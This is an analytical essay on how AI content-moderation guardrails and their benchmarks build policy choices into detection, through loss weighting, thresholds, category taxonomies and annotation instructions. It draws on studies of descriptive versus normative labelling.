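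But builders often give harmful examples extra weight, because harmful posts are rare and a detector could otherwise do quite well by ignoring them. If the builder multiplies the loss on harmful examples by $w$, the best score becomes

$$f=\frac{wp}{wp+(1-p)}$$

With $w=9$, a post with a 10% chance of being harmful gets a score of 0.5. The score now includes the homework helper's view that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If the forum blocks everything that scores at least 0.5, it will unknowingly apply the homework helper's policy. Including nine copies of each harmful example in the training data has the same effect as the weight, so a decision about sampling can also be a decision about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

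An operator can largely correct for this. If it knows $w$, it can recover the probability as $p=f/(f+w(1-f))$; otherwise, it can recalibrate the scores on a representative sample of labelled posts. The correction is imperfect because a detector of limited capacity also learns different distinctions when the weights change. No such formula removes the effect of the rule about doubtful posts, and recalibrating with labels that follow the rule would preserve it, so someone has to review the posts again to remove it.

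The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes guardrail models from Alibaba's Qwen team, shows that raising the ratio of safe to unsafe training examples from 1:1 to 2:1 made the model more permissive, so it classified some borderline cases as safe instead of unsafe. In the formula, this change corresponds to $w=1/2$, which lowers a score of 0.5 to 0.33.

The team then used this sensitivity to find borderline examples. They split the training data in half, trained a strict and a loose model on each half using different mixtures, and had each pair label the other half. They labelled an example "controversial" when the two models disagreed. The report contradicts itself about which mixture produces the strict model, but the method only requires the models to differ. This is a fairly honest way to hedge, because the label marks cases whose verdict depends on how the builder mixed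 the data.

### Strict and loose settings

Qwen3Guard's generative version outputs "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". Its strict setting treats controversial content as unsafe, and its loose setting treats it as safe. The largest model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, does better or worse on users' prompts depending on which setting goes with which benchmark. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports these F1 scores:

| Benchmark | Loose | Strict | Change |
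|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 81.8 | 88.7 | +6.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.1 | 68.1 | −13.0 |
| ToxicChat | 81.3 | 63.7 | −17.6 |

F1 is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of harmful items that the guardrail flags, $FP$ is the number of false alarms and $FN$ is the number of misses. (Papers usually multiply the result by 100.) "Harmful" here means only that the benchmark's labels count the item as harmful.

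Suppose that 100 prompts include 30 that everyone considers harmful, 20 that are controversial and 50 that everyone considers harmless. A strict guardrail flags the harmful and controversial prompts, while a loose one flags only the harmful ones. If the benchmark's annotators labelled the controversial prompts harmful, the strict guardrail scores 100 and the loose one scores $100 \times 60/(60+20)=75$. If they labelled them harmless, the scores are reversed. Both guardrails classify the other 80 prompts correctly, so the difference in scores comes entirely from how the annotators labelled the controversial ones.

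Changing from loose to strict also flags the controversial prompts. This raises F1 only if the fraction of them that the benchmark labels harmful is more than half the loose F1. The loose scores are all about 81, so the threshold is about 41%. The share of controversial prompts labeled harmful must therefore be above 41% on Aegis, where F1 rose, and below 41% on the other two benchmarks, where it fell.

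This suggests that the benchmarks embed different standards but doesn't prove it, because their prompts also differ. Perhaps the controversial prompts in ToxicChat are milder. The Qwen team interprets the results as a difference in policies, with Aegis stricter and OpenAI Moderation more permissive. Their measurements differ from those in the table, especially on Aegis, where F1 rises from 76.0 to 91.4, but all three changes go in the same direction. They also found another guardrail, WildGuard-7B, fits Aegis well but is too restrictive for OpenAI Moderation.

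Benchmarks disagree more about users' prompts than about chatbots' answers. The Qwen team thinks this is because some benchmarks label borderline prompts as safe on the assumption that the chatbot will answer them safely, while others label them as unsafe so that risky prompts are stopped before they reach the chatbot. This explanation fits Rudner's argument well, because missing a harmful prompt is less serious when the chatbot is likely to refuse it anyway. If the Qwen team is right, the labels already contain someone's assumption about what happens after the guardrail, before an operator chooses a threshold.

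The choice of setting also affects a guardrail's benchmark score. The Qwen report gives the largest model an average F1 of 90.0 on seven sets of English prompts, using whichever setting does better on each set. With either setting fixed throughout, the average is about 86. The extra roughly four points come from knowing which standard each benchmark uses. An operator with a new policy can't look that up in advance. Wang and Li object that an operator must also accept or reject the "controversial" label as a whole, and they prefer a continuous threshold.

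*YuFeng-XGuard* gives continuous scores, and an operator can change its thresholds of 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for answers. Each threshold applies only to the probability of the single most likely category, which is harder to notice than the thresholds themselves. Suppose the model gives a prompt a 40% chance of being a threat, a 30% chance of being cyberbullying and a 30% chance of being safe. The prompt passes at a threshold of 0.5 because no single category reaches 50%, even though the model gives it a 70% chance of belonging to some risk category. If the builder had merged the two risk categories, the guardrail would have blocked the prompt.

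### Severity scores

A severity score like FlexGuard's might avoid some of these problems. Ding and colleagues set its default thresholds for strict, moderate and loose operators at 20, 40 and 60 out of 100. Their experiments show that reporting a number isn't enough. They trained one version on continuous scores drawn at random from a high or low range, depending only on whether the example was labeled unsafe or safe in an old dataset. Its F1 on prompts, averaged over the three levels of strictness, was 64.6, compared with 64.3 for a version trained on the plain labels. The full system, trained on scores that a language model assigned using a rubric, averaged 81.8, so the useful information came from grading the content by severity.

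The rubric for prompts contains a good deal of policy. Under it, the judge model must recommend an action as well as a score: answer normally up to 40, add a warning from 41 to 60, refuse but offer an alternative from 61 to 80, and refuse outright above 80. The highest band's description includes an "explicit policy-violating request". The trigger words for illegal behaviour include using a VPN to get around restrictions, which is a crime in some places and ordinary in others. The privacy levels are more descriptive, and range from a single detail such as a surname to a full identity number.

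Using a single scale also requires comparing different kinds of harm. A prompt that uses a slur and one that asks vaguely about bypassing a restriction both belong in the band from 41 to 60, though an operator may well think one is much worse. FlexGuard reports a category along with the score, so the operator could set a different threshold for each category, but Ding and colleagues' default thresholds treat the two prompts alike.

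The team's adjustment of the training scores to fit older datasets can also give different scores to examples that the judge scored alike. A raw score of 70 becomes 28 if the old label was "safe" and 82 if it was "unsafe", so the moderate operator would allow the first example and block the second. The adjustment does correct some mistakes, since it raised the judge's agreement with human annotators on prompts from 69.9% to 72.1%. But it also favors the old labels where they differ from the judge's scores only because they reflect a different standard.

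The score also depends on the penalty used in training. FlexGuard penalises overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. Suppose that six in ten similar-looking posts have a severity of 20 and the rest have a severity of 90. The model then does best by reporting 20 for all of them. If the builder penalised underestimates three times as heavily, it would do best by reporting 90. The standard loss for probabilities doesn't have this problem, which is another reason to report a probability for each severity level.

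### Risk assessment and risk management

American regulators have tried a similar separation for decades. In 1983 the US National Research Council, which advises the federal government, distinguished risk assessment from risk management in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. Assessors estimate how much harm a chemical might do, and managers decide what to do about it, taking costs and politics into account. The council wanted a clear conceptual distinction but didn't recommend putting the two jobs in separate organisations. It also recognised that assessors have to make assumptions where the scientific evidence is incomplete, and that choosing these assumptions involves policy judgments, so it recommended written guidelines for those choices.

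The dioxin dispute shows how much such an assumption can matter. The rat study couldn't establish whether there is a dose below which dioxin causes no cancer, because groups of 50 rats are too small to reveal a 1% increase. According to Douglas, countries that assumed a safe dose set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than countries that didn't. A manager who received only the final estimate of risk would have accepted the choice of assumption without seeing it.

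The council's later reports kept assessment and management distinct but called for the people doing them to work more closely together. *Understanding Risk* (1996) recommended that officials and the people affected by a decision deliberate with analysts from the beginning, including about how to formulate the problem. *Science and Decisions* (2009) added a planning stage in which managers and assessors work out, before the assessment begins, which options it should help compare.

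Under the 1983 approach, a guardrail's developers would publish the rule for doubtful posts, the weights used in training and the reasons for both. Under the 2009 approach, they would also ask operators which policies they are considering before anyone labels the data. A forum that wants to allow slurs in quotations but not in insults needs labels that distinguish the two, because adjusting the threshold later can't separate them.

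## Whether the categories limit which policies can be written

If a detector reports only "contains a slur", any rule based on its findings must treat quoting a slur the same as using one as an insult. Even a detector that reports only plain facts limits policies in this way. A simple test shows which policies an operator can write from a detector's findings.

### The test

Let $A(x)$ be everything the detection layer reports about an item $x$, and let $P(x)$ be the verdict the operator wants. The operator can write the policy as a rule over the findings if some function $f$ gives $P(x)=f(A(x))$ for every item. Such a function exists if and only if, for every two items $x$ and $x'$,

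$$A(x)=A(x')\ \Rightarrow\ P(x)=P(x')$$

In words, the policy must never treat two items differently when they have the same findings.

The proof is short. If $f$ exists and two items have the same findings, then $f$ receives the same input both times and returns the same verdict, so $P(x)=f(A(x))=f(A(x'))=P(x')$. For the other direction, assume the policy never treats items with the same findings differently. For each set of findings, pick any item that has them and let $f$ return the policy's verdict on that item. It doesn't matter which item one picks, because they all get the same verdict, so $f(A(x))=P(x)$ for every item. (If no item has a particular set of findings, $f$ can return anything.)

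An image guardrail might check separately whether a photograph shows alcohol and whether it shows a child. Its operator might want to block only photographs of children drinking alcohol.

| Alcohol | Child | Example | Wanted verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | A mountain | Pass |
| No | Yes | A school play | Pass |
| Yes | No | A bar | Pass |
| Yes | Yes | A child drinking beer | Block |
| Yes | Yes | A family dinner with wine on the table | Pass |

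Two yes-or-no answers have four possible combinations, which allow $2^4=16$ policies. The child with the beer and the family dinner produce the same combination, so each of the 16 policies either blocks both or allows both.

Failing the test isn't always serious. If $q_v$ is the share of items with findings $v$ that the operator wants to block, even the best rule gets a fraction

$$\sum_v \Pr(A(x)=v)\,\min(q_v,\,1-q_v)$$

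of all verdicts wrong. If 95 of every 100 photographs with both alcohol and a child are family dinners, a rule that allows them all makes five mistakes per 100. An operator might accept that, or add a third question, "Is a child drinking alcohol?", which removes the problem.

The number of policies a list allows is a poor measure of its flexibility. The seven questions about regulated goods in the cigarette example have 128 combinations of answers, which allow $2^{128}$ policies, more than $10^{38}$. None of these policies allows e-cigarettes and blocks cigarettes, because a single attribute covers both. The answers also don't record which product is being consumed. A picture of a man swallowing a tablet next to a packet of cigarettes and one of a man smoking next to a bottle of tablets both get "yes" for tobacco, medical drugs and consumption. An online pharmacy therefore can't write a policy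 that allows the first picture and blocks the second, even if it wants to show customers how to take a tablet but doesn't want pictures of smoking.

### Facts and judgments in PolicyShiftBench

PolicyShiftBench (July 2026) is a good place to look for such limits because Song and colleagues published every attribute and every rule. It has seven risk categories, including nudity, violence, privacy and cultural sensitivity, and 28 test policies that fit settings such as a lingerie shop, a school and a news archive. Each test case combines an image with one policy from each category, and the correct verdict is "block" if any of the seven policies forbids the image. The 2,000 cases use only 265 images, nearly all of which are blocked in some cases and allowed in others.

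Many of the attributes are as factual as Song and colleagues intended, including cigarettes, QR codes, web links, pork, and legible or unmistakable brand logos. People who disagree about whether to ban advertising should still agree about whether a picture shows the Nike swoosh.

Other attributes require more judgment. One covers images "promoting" terrorism or hate ideologies. Its examples include swastikas without qualification, Confederate flags only "in hate contexts", and burning effigies. But the swastika is also a Hindu and Buddhist symbol, and crowds in northern India burn effigies of the demon king Ravana every autumn. Classifying such a picture requires judging whether it promotes anything, and a model that just follows the examples could label a religious festival as extremism.

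The attribute for medical drugs covers "legitimate" pharmaceutical products, which a model can recognise by their packaging, a pharmacy setting or a clear therapeutic purpose. The attribute for hard drugs lists syringes with needles as an example of paraphernalia. Taken literally, that includes a diabetic's insulin syringe on a kitchen table. All six of the catalogue's policies on regulated goods (four for testing and two used only in training) block hard drugs, so a "yes" for this attribute leads to a block under any of them.

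Severe skin disease counts as "visually disturbing" tissue, along with internal organs. That attribute describes how other people react to the patient, whereas "shows a severe skin condition" would describe the patient. For counterfeit goods, a model has to judge whether the maker meant to deceive or to satirise. The attribute for sexualised images of minors includes a note calling it a critical "Red Line", which is a judgement about what to forbid. That note probably matters little, because hardly any operator wants to allow such images, and a judgement built into an attribute matters most when operators disagree about what to forbid.

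The catalogue also sorts its attributes into "triggers", which may be reasons to block, and "exemptions", which may be reasons to allow. The rules don't have to follow this policy-like sorting. For example, the strict family policy blocks sumo wrestling, although the catalogue lists nudity in sport as an exemption.

### Cruelty and slaughter

An attribute can limit which policies can be written even if everyone agrees on the answer. One of the attributes for violence covers humans "killing, slaughtering, or abusing animals", including hunting trophies. A photograph of a farmer lawfully slaughtering a sheep with a knife and one of a man torturing a dog with the same kind of knife both get "yes" for this attribute. Both also get "yes" for real graphic violence because there is blood, the same answers about the knife, and "no" for everything else. A policy based only on these answers therefore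 can't allow one photograph and forbid the other.

A farming forum would want to allow the first photograph and block the second. No rule over these attributes can do that, according to the test. Of the catalogue's seven policies on violence, four block every image with this attribute and one allows every such image. The other two make exceptions for news records or for fiction, which don't help the farmers. The merging doesn't affect the policy for an animal welfare and vegan community, because it blocks both photographs anyway. The merged attribute therefore suits people who think slaughter is as bad as abuse much better than it suits people who don't.

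The nudity category has a similar problem. One attribute covers genitals, the anus and female nipples, and no attribute covers a bare male chest. An operator that wants the same rule for men's and women's chests therefore can't block both, and it can't allow both without also allowing genitals. Grouping body parts this way involves a moral judgment, even though detecting a nipple doesn't.

In the cultural sensitivity category, the merging changes what the policies block. A single "cultural taboo" attribute covers wearing shoes on tatami mats, standing chopsticks upright in rice, pointing the soles of one's feet at people and passing things with the left hand. The written policy for Japan mentions the shoes, and the one for India mentions the feet and the left hand. But the code for both policies blocks everything with that attribute, so the Indian policy blocks shoes on tatami and the Japanese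 policy blocks passing things with the left hand. A training policy for a site about Mediterranean food also blocks upright chopsticks.

Someone decided which differences the answers about the sheep or the nipple would record, and that decision favours some policies over others. Each answer can still be correct and free of judgment, just as choosing to measure the temperature doesn't affect what the thermometer reads. A detection layer can therefore be neutral in every finding and still not serve all operators equally well.

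### What agreement between the models shows

The three models were unanimous on 97.5% of 475,569 decisions, or 53 decisions for each of 8,973 images. (The catalogue describes 54 attributes, so one seems to be missing from the count.) The other 11,882 decisions were two-to-one votes, about 1.3 per image. Agreement this high is not very impressive, because most of the questions are easy. A photograph of a beach obviously contains no passport, cannabis or scam text. Three models that ignored the images and each answered "yes" at random to 2% of the questions would still be unanimous $0.98^3+0.02^3\approx 94\%$ of the time. A more informative measure would be how often the models agreed when at least one of them answered "yes", reported separately for "promoting" terrorism and for license plates.

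Even perfect agreement would show only that the answers are consistent. All three models could correctly classify both the sheep and the dog as "cruelty or slaughter", because the definition covers both. The models also received the same instructions, which told each one that it was a professional content safety analyst and named the risk category before asking the questions. This gave their answers a common framing.

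Song and colleagues also had people check the benchmark's verdicts, but not its attributes. Without seeing the official verdict, the reviewers matched it in 88% of cases in one half of the benchmark and 90% in the other. When they saw it, they considered it reasonable 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the verdicts follow from the written policies. But the policies use the same phrases as the attributes, so a reviewer applying a rule against "animal cruelty or slaughter" has no reason to object that it combines two things.

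### Three default lists

Most operators don't write a list of attributes. They install a guardrail that comes with a taxonomy, and the test applies to that too.

The 28 categories in *YuFeng-XGuard* come from an earlier benchmark, S-Eval. The developers adopted an existing taxonomy because a new proprietary one could introduce its own biases, although five of the developers also co-wrote S-Eval. One category, Social Disruption, includes inciting "illegal assemblies". Whether a call to join a march fits that description depends on where the march takes place and whether local law requires a permit. Another, Social Ethics, covers content that violates "widely accepted societal moral standards", such as promoting cheating or extreme selfishness. This could be a description of what people in a society condemn, but it doesn't specify which society. The developers acknowledge that the taxonomy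 may not fit the culture and laws of every region.

One of the eight main categories in Ant Group's guardrail is politically sensitive content. According to *SingGuard*, this includes "malicious caricature" of political leaders, distorted accounts of sensitive historical events, and advocacy aimed at "fundamentally changing or overthrowing" a political system. An essay arguing that Britain should peacefully abolish its monarchy seems to fall into this category.

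MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops benchmarks for the AI industry, has a list with no political category. Its 12 hazards appear in *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark for chatbots' answers, which says openly that the definitions determine when an answer violates policy. Some of them contain lines that nobody could find by looking harder at the text. For example, the definition of defamation permits damaging falsehoods about people who have been dead for at least 25 years, and forbids them about the living. (It doesn't settle the case of someone who died ten years ago.)

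The differences are easiest to see by applying the written definitions to the same content. The table is based on a literal reading of them, and the models might behave differently.

| Content | Alibaba's list | Ant Group's list | MLCommons list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the lawful slaughter of a sheep | No category for animals | Covered, as killing a domestic animal | Not covered, because it is lawful |
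| "All estate agents are vermin" | Covered, as abusive language | Unclear | Explicitly acceptable |
| A peaceful argument for abolishing a monarchy | Probably not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Advising a teenager to skip school | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A polling station's correct opening hours, with no disclaimer | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, as unqualified electoral advice |

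Each list covers something that the other two don't. An operator that uses one list as its detection layer can switch off a category it dislikes, but it can't block content that no category covers. It also can't switch off only part of a category. Ant Group's category for ordinary animals includes both killing and torture, so the farming forum couldn't switch off detection of killing without also losing detection of torture. Alibaba and Ant Group let operators rewrite the categories in the prompt, which solves this, but then the model no longer detects anything independently of the policy.

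There is some evidence that taxonomies have more in common than this suggests, at least in the topics they cover. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) compared an earlier version of the MLCommons list with 17 other taxonomies and found similar categories. But two lists can both have a category for hate and still disagree about whether it protects estate agents. Lists with the same name can also differ. *Llama Guard*, a page of documentation from Mozilla.ai, says that Meta's guardrail uses the MLCommons taxonomy, but gives that taxonomy 14 categories instead of 12.

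Benchmark scores are consistent with this. In the tests reported in *YuFeng-XGuard*, Alibaba's model has an F1 of 92.5 on prompts from S-Eval, whose taxonomy it shares, and 72.3 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 scores lower on S-Eval (68.0) than on OpenAI's benchmark (79.0). Alibaba's model also trained on S-Eval data, so familiarity with that kind of prompt may explain part of the difference.

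### Removing the disagreements

The written definitions matter less because Alibaba's model, by default, learns the boundaries of its categories from training examples rather than from the prompt. How the developers handled contradictory examples therefore helps determine what each category covers.

When the developers relabelled examples from many sources under one taxonomy, they dropped some of those whose label flipped between safe and unsafe. *YuFeng-XGuard* gives a figure of about 10% of the data, which could be the share that flipped or only the share the developers removed. Either way, at least about a tenth of the examples changed label under the new taxonomy, and some of those stayed in the training data.

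Many of the old labels were probably mistakes. But others must have been correct by the standard of whoever wrote them, and these are the examples where an operator's policy makes a difference. The model learns only one side of the disagreement if the developers keep such an example with the new label, and neither side if they delete it. Similarly, the developers translated an existing safety dataset into other languages, kept the original labels and removed the cases where the labels no longer matched. This removes bad translations, but it would also remove a remark that is harmless in one language and a serious insult in another.

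Ant Group's procedure is stricter. *SingGuard* describes sending ambiguous examples, including those whose label might flip between safe and unsafe, to several language models. The team kept an example only if the models agreed, and discarded it if it failed a further check of the safe-or-unsafe label. If an example passed that check but its category was in doubt, the team could reuse it as a hard case, so the data could include disputes about the kind of harm but not about whether a post was harmful. On a set of examples labelled by people, the procedure was right more than 90% of the time, though we can infer little from this about the examples it discarded.

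Both teams later added synthetic examples in which the verdict on the same content depends on a written rule. These examples teach the model that policies can differ, but they don't restore the original disagreements, which the Qwen team chose to keep under the label "controversial".

### Finer attributes

The natural reply is to ask finer questions. Instead of "cruelty or slaughter", the detection layer could report whether an animal dies, whether someone stunned it first, whether anyone is hitting it, and whether the scene is a farm or a slaughterhouse. The farming forum could then write a rule that separates most slaughter from most abuse. The rule would still get some cases wrong, because people also abuse animals in slaughterhouses, but the forum could add more questions to deal with those. McDowell raised the general question of whether this approach can ever capture thick words well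 enough, and one could answer it for "abuse" by trying.

Asking more detailed questions can cause more harmless images to be blocked by mistake. The strict school policy in PolicyShiftBench blocks an image if any of 11 attributes is present. If each attribute is wrongly reported as present in 1% of harmless images, and the errors are independent, the policy blocks $1-0.99^{11}\approx 10\%$ of harmless images. With 50 attributes and the same error rate, it would block about 39%. Detailed questions also can't detect differences that aren't visible in the image. A photograph of a licensed slaughterhouse could look exactly like one of an unlicensed slaughterhouse, so the operator would need information from elsewhere to tell them apart.

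Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, created much finer categories. They collected more than 150 policy documents from eight areas, such as finance, education and social media, and used a language model to extract over 1,000 rules and group them into more than 400 risk categories. They did this partly because a category like privacy violation means different things on a social network and in a human resources department. But the added detail comes from what companies and regulators have already decided to forbid, so finer categories can contain more policy than broad ones.

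How fine a list needs to be depends on the policies it has to serve. For a fixed set of policies $P_1,\dots,P_k$, the coarsest findings that work for all of them are

$$A(x)=(P_1(x),\dots,P_k(x))$$

which is just the list of verdicts. Any findings that support all the policies have to separate two items whenever at least one policy does, and the list of verdicts separates them only then. For the vegan community and the farming forum, three findings are enough: both block it (the dog), only the vegans block it (the sheep), or neither does. A builder that knows its customers' policies could stop there, but its detection layer would contain nothing except their policies.

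At the other extreme, a builder might want findings that support every possible policy. Then no two different items can ever have the same findings. If two did, the policy "block the first and allow the second" would fail the test. But findings that are unique to each item identify it completely, so they are the whole content in another form. A detection layer that reports all of this has detected nothing in particular, and the policy layer has to do all the work of interpreting it. (A score with enough decimal places could pass the test in the same empty way, by giving every post its own number.)

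Guardrails that read the policy and the content together are already at this extreme. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, noticed that safety benchmarks have incompatible categories because they follow different policies, so they put the taxonomy in the prompt, where it can vary, instead of looking for a single list. They trained their guardrail on 19 taxonomies containing 167 policies. It can use categories from many sources, but it has no fixed set of its own that an auditor could call the detection layer.

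Useful lists of attributes lie between these extremes, and they can change. The models that labelled PolicyShiftBench answer questions written in ordinary English, so an operator whose new policy needs a new distinction could add a question without retraining anything. The operator would do best to ask it in a separate prompt, because adding it to the existing one could change the old answers. Ant Group's team found that its model judged content more reliably when it checked each rule separately than when all the rules shared one prompt. The operator would also need to have kept the original images, because the stored answers don't record the new distinction, such as which animals were sheep.

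## Whether people label facts and rule violations the same way

An operator who adds a question to a list of attributes assumes that people would answer it the same way whether or not they knew which rule it was for. On this assumption, if annotators say a dog in a photograph looks aggressive, a building that bans aggressive dogs can use their answer. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Judging facts, judging norms* and found that it often fails, at least for features as vague as aggression.

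### Four invented codes

The researchers wrote four short codes based on real ones. Each code forbids anything that has at least one of three features.

| Setting | Forbidden features |
|---|---|
| Clothes in an office or school | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
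| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive |
| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about race, religion, gender and the like; threats; obscene language |

They avoided features that require specialist knowledge or guesses about someone's intentions, and left "sexually provocative" out of the dress code. For each code, they took 2,000 photographs or comments from existing datasets, choosing ones that arguably had at least one of the features. The 3,373 annotators, all in the United States or Canada, worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

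Annotators in the descriptive group answered "yes" or "no" about each feature without seeing the code. If a person answered "yes" to any feature, the researchers counted the item as a violation for that person. Annotators in the normative group read the code, said whether the item violated it, and marked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people in each group labelled every item.

The descriptive group's answers correspond to $A(x)$, and the researchers' calculation corresponds to $f_p$. Each code depends only on its three features, so one would expect both groups to find violations equally often.

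The descriptive group found more violations under all four codes. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Zewe's MIT news report on the research, *Study*, gives a range from 8% for the dress code (about 10% in the paper) to 20% for the dogs. That measure ignores which group found more violations, so chance alone makes it positive. If half of all people would call an item a violation, two random groups of 20 will differ by 12.5 points on average. The first set of gaps takes direction into account, so it is better evidence.

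The two groups differed significantly on 37.8% of the individual meals but only 3.5% of the comments, which are the closest of the four settings to what most guardrails check. With the usual 5% cut-off for significance, chance could produce about that many differences among the comments, so the study gives little reason to think that the groups would judge any particular comment differently. However, the average shift across all 2,000 comments was too consistent to be chance.

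The gap was usually largest for contentious items, which the researchers defined as those with at least 20% disagreement in the descriptive group. Among contentious meals, 63% got significantly different verdicts. Clear items leave less room for a gap, because people can see that a man in a suit isn't showing much skin whether or not they know the dress code.

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items with normative labels. The classifiers trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and raised more false alarms. The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. For comments, normative labels improved a small classifier's accuracy by 5.54%, while switching to a larger classifier without changing the labels improved it by only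 2.12%. But the results for comments were noisy, and some statistical tests found no significant difference.

A classifier will do better on the kind of label it learned from, so the comparison doesn't establish that the normative labels are the right ones. But it does show a problem for guardrails that compute verdicts from attributes. Suppose that people who see only the questions call 60 of 100 borderline dogs aggressive, while people who know the pet code would call only 42 of them violations. Even if a detector trained on the first group's answers reproduced them perfectly, and the software applied the ban exactly as written, the building would still exclude 18 dogs that people applying the rule themselves would allow. An auditor who checked the detector and the software separately would find nothing wrong with either.

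### Possible explanations

Vague wording can't explain the gap on its own. People disagree about how big a large dog is, but both groups interpreted the same words, so vagueness should have produced disagreement within each group and no consistent difference between them. Vagueness does seem to make the gap possible, since most of the difference is in close calls.

The normative group also knew more about the situation. The same outfit can show a lot of skin for an office but not for a night out. To test whether this explained the difference in answers, the researchers told a third group what the answers would be used for, such as judging whether a dog "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces", but didn't show them the code. This group's answers didn't differ significantly from the descriptive group's for meals and dogs. But its answers still differed from the normative group's under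 all four codes.

Part of the gap may come from combining three answers. If someone has a 10% chance of carelessly answering "yes" to each question, the chance of at least one careless "yes" across the three is $1-0.9^3\approx 27\%$. Someone who answers a single question about the code has only one chance to make that mistake. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the descriptive group also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often. The normative group might have reported fewer features to be consistent with verdicts they had already given, but on a subset of the items, asking about the features first made no significant difference to the verdicts. Asking whether an item complied with the code, instead of whether it violated it, also made no significant difference.

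Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that the annotators were being lenient. Wrongly calling a dog aggressive is only a mistaken description, whereas wrongly finding a violation could harm its owner. The threshold formula from decision theory shows how an annotator could answer differently while being equally sure about the same dog. Suppose an annotator is 60% sure that a dog counts as aggressive. If both kinds of mistake seem equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and the annotator answers "yes". If a false accusation seems twice as bad as a missed violation, the threshold is $2/(2+1)\approx 0.67$ and the annotator answers "no".

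Rudner made this point about scientists, and it also applies to people doing small paid tasks. It is fairly good news for people who want to separate detection from policy, because if leniency affects all items alike, an operator could keep the descriptive labels and require a larger share of annotators to answer "yes", perhaps 70% instead of half. The preference for leniency would then be in the policy layer, where the operator can see it and change it.

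Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that normative judgment is holistic and doesn't divide neatly into finding facts and applying a rule. If they are right, no single threshold will fix the descriptive labels, because knowing the rule changes people's answers about some items much more than others. Items on which the descriptive group gave similar answers were often judged violations by different shares of the normative group, though with only 20 people in each group, some of that variation must be noise. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test why the gap exists, and leniency seems at least as plausible an explanation as holism.

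The design also has weaknesses. The researchers released the groups' tasks one after another instead of assigning people at random from a single pool. The gap remained after they controlled for age and gender, but only some of the annotators had given that information. They also left for later work how the gap depends on how subjective a feature is. It would probably be much smaller for "contains a lit cigarette" than for "appears aggressive".

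### Later work

There doesn't seem to be a direct replication, but the original team found the same tendency in classifiers trained on a large existing dataset of comments. *Leveraging Contextual Counterfactuals Toward Belief Calibration* (2023) adopts the explanation based on unequal consequences of errors, and adds that people probably imagined different consequences under the two sets of instructions.

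Some researchers have since tried to keep moral judgments out of factual labels by restricting the annotators' vocabulary. *NoRA* (2026), a dataset about what a person wearing a camera should do next, had annotators list five to ten facts about each scene, then link those facts to reasons for acting. When they could describe the visible evidence instead, they were to avoid words that judge as well as describe, such as "rude" and "irresponsible". This restriction should prevent some open condemnation. But the annotators still knew that the facts had to be relevant to a decision, and the gap for dogs and meals appeared even though "large" and "fried" aren't words of condemnation.

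Language models can also give factual and normative answers that don't match. *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024) tested GPT-4, Gemini and Claude on real videos from home security cameras, asking separately whether a crime was happening and whether to call the police. All three sometimes recommended calling the police after answering that there was no crime. These models are old now, and calling the police before a crime happens can be reasonable, but an operator couldn't have predicted the recommendations from the factual answers.

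The November paper *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) describes something closer to the leniency in people. Models judged whether an exchange broke a particular rule, with either that rule alone or all 57 rules in the prompt. They found fewer violations of a rule when it appeared with the others. This comparison differs from Balagopalan's because the models were asked to judge violations in both cases. But it suggests that the number of violations found can depend on what else is in the prompt, even when the rule and the content stay the same.

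### The annotator's own view or a guideline

Whoever commissions labels must also decide whose standard the annotators should use. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two approaches. In descriptive annotation, people give their own opinions, so the labels serve as a detailed survey of their views. In prescriptive annotation, people apply a written guideline, and their own opinions are a source of error.

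To compare the two, the researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second used a detailed guideline to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third made the same decision using only a short definition.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' κ |
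|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The figures for the first group imply a $P_e$ of about 67%, so its 74% agreement isn't much better than chance. The short definition didn't help at all. Röttger and colleagues also found that the first and third groups disagreed about much the same posts, which suggests that people with only a brief definition mostly use their own judgment. A taxonomy that defines each category in a sentence may well have the same effect on annotators.

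The guideline produced agreement without making the labels neutral. If it had defined insults against estate agents as hateful, annotators could have applied that rule just as consistently. High agreement on prescriptive labels is evidence that people understood the guideline. When descriptive labels vary, they may accurately reflect disagreement among people. Röttger and colleagues think that either approach can be right for a given purpose, but that many datasets do neither properly because their creators never decided which one to use.

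Röttger and Balagopalan use "descriptive" differently. Balagopalan and colleagues point out that both of Röttger's approaches are descriptive by their definition, because both ask whether a post is hateful, not whether it breaks a platform's policy. The distinction is subtle when a guideline defines hate speech in detail. Still, researchers can choose the standard annotators apply separately from the question they ask them. For example, annotators could judge whether a dog is aggressive by their own standard or by a guideline that mentions bared teeth, and in either case they might or might not know that their answer could get the dog banned. A detailed guideline would probably shrink the gap between factual labels and rule-violation labels by leaving fewer close calls.

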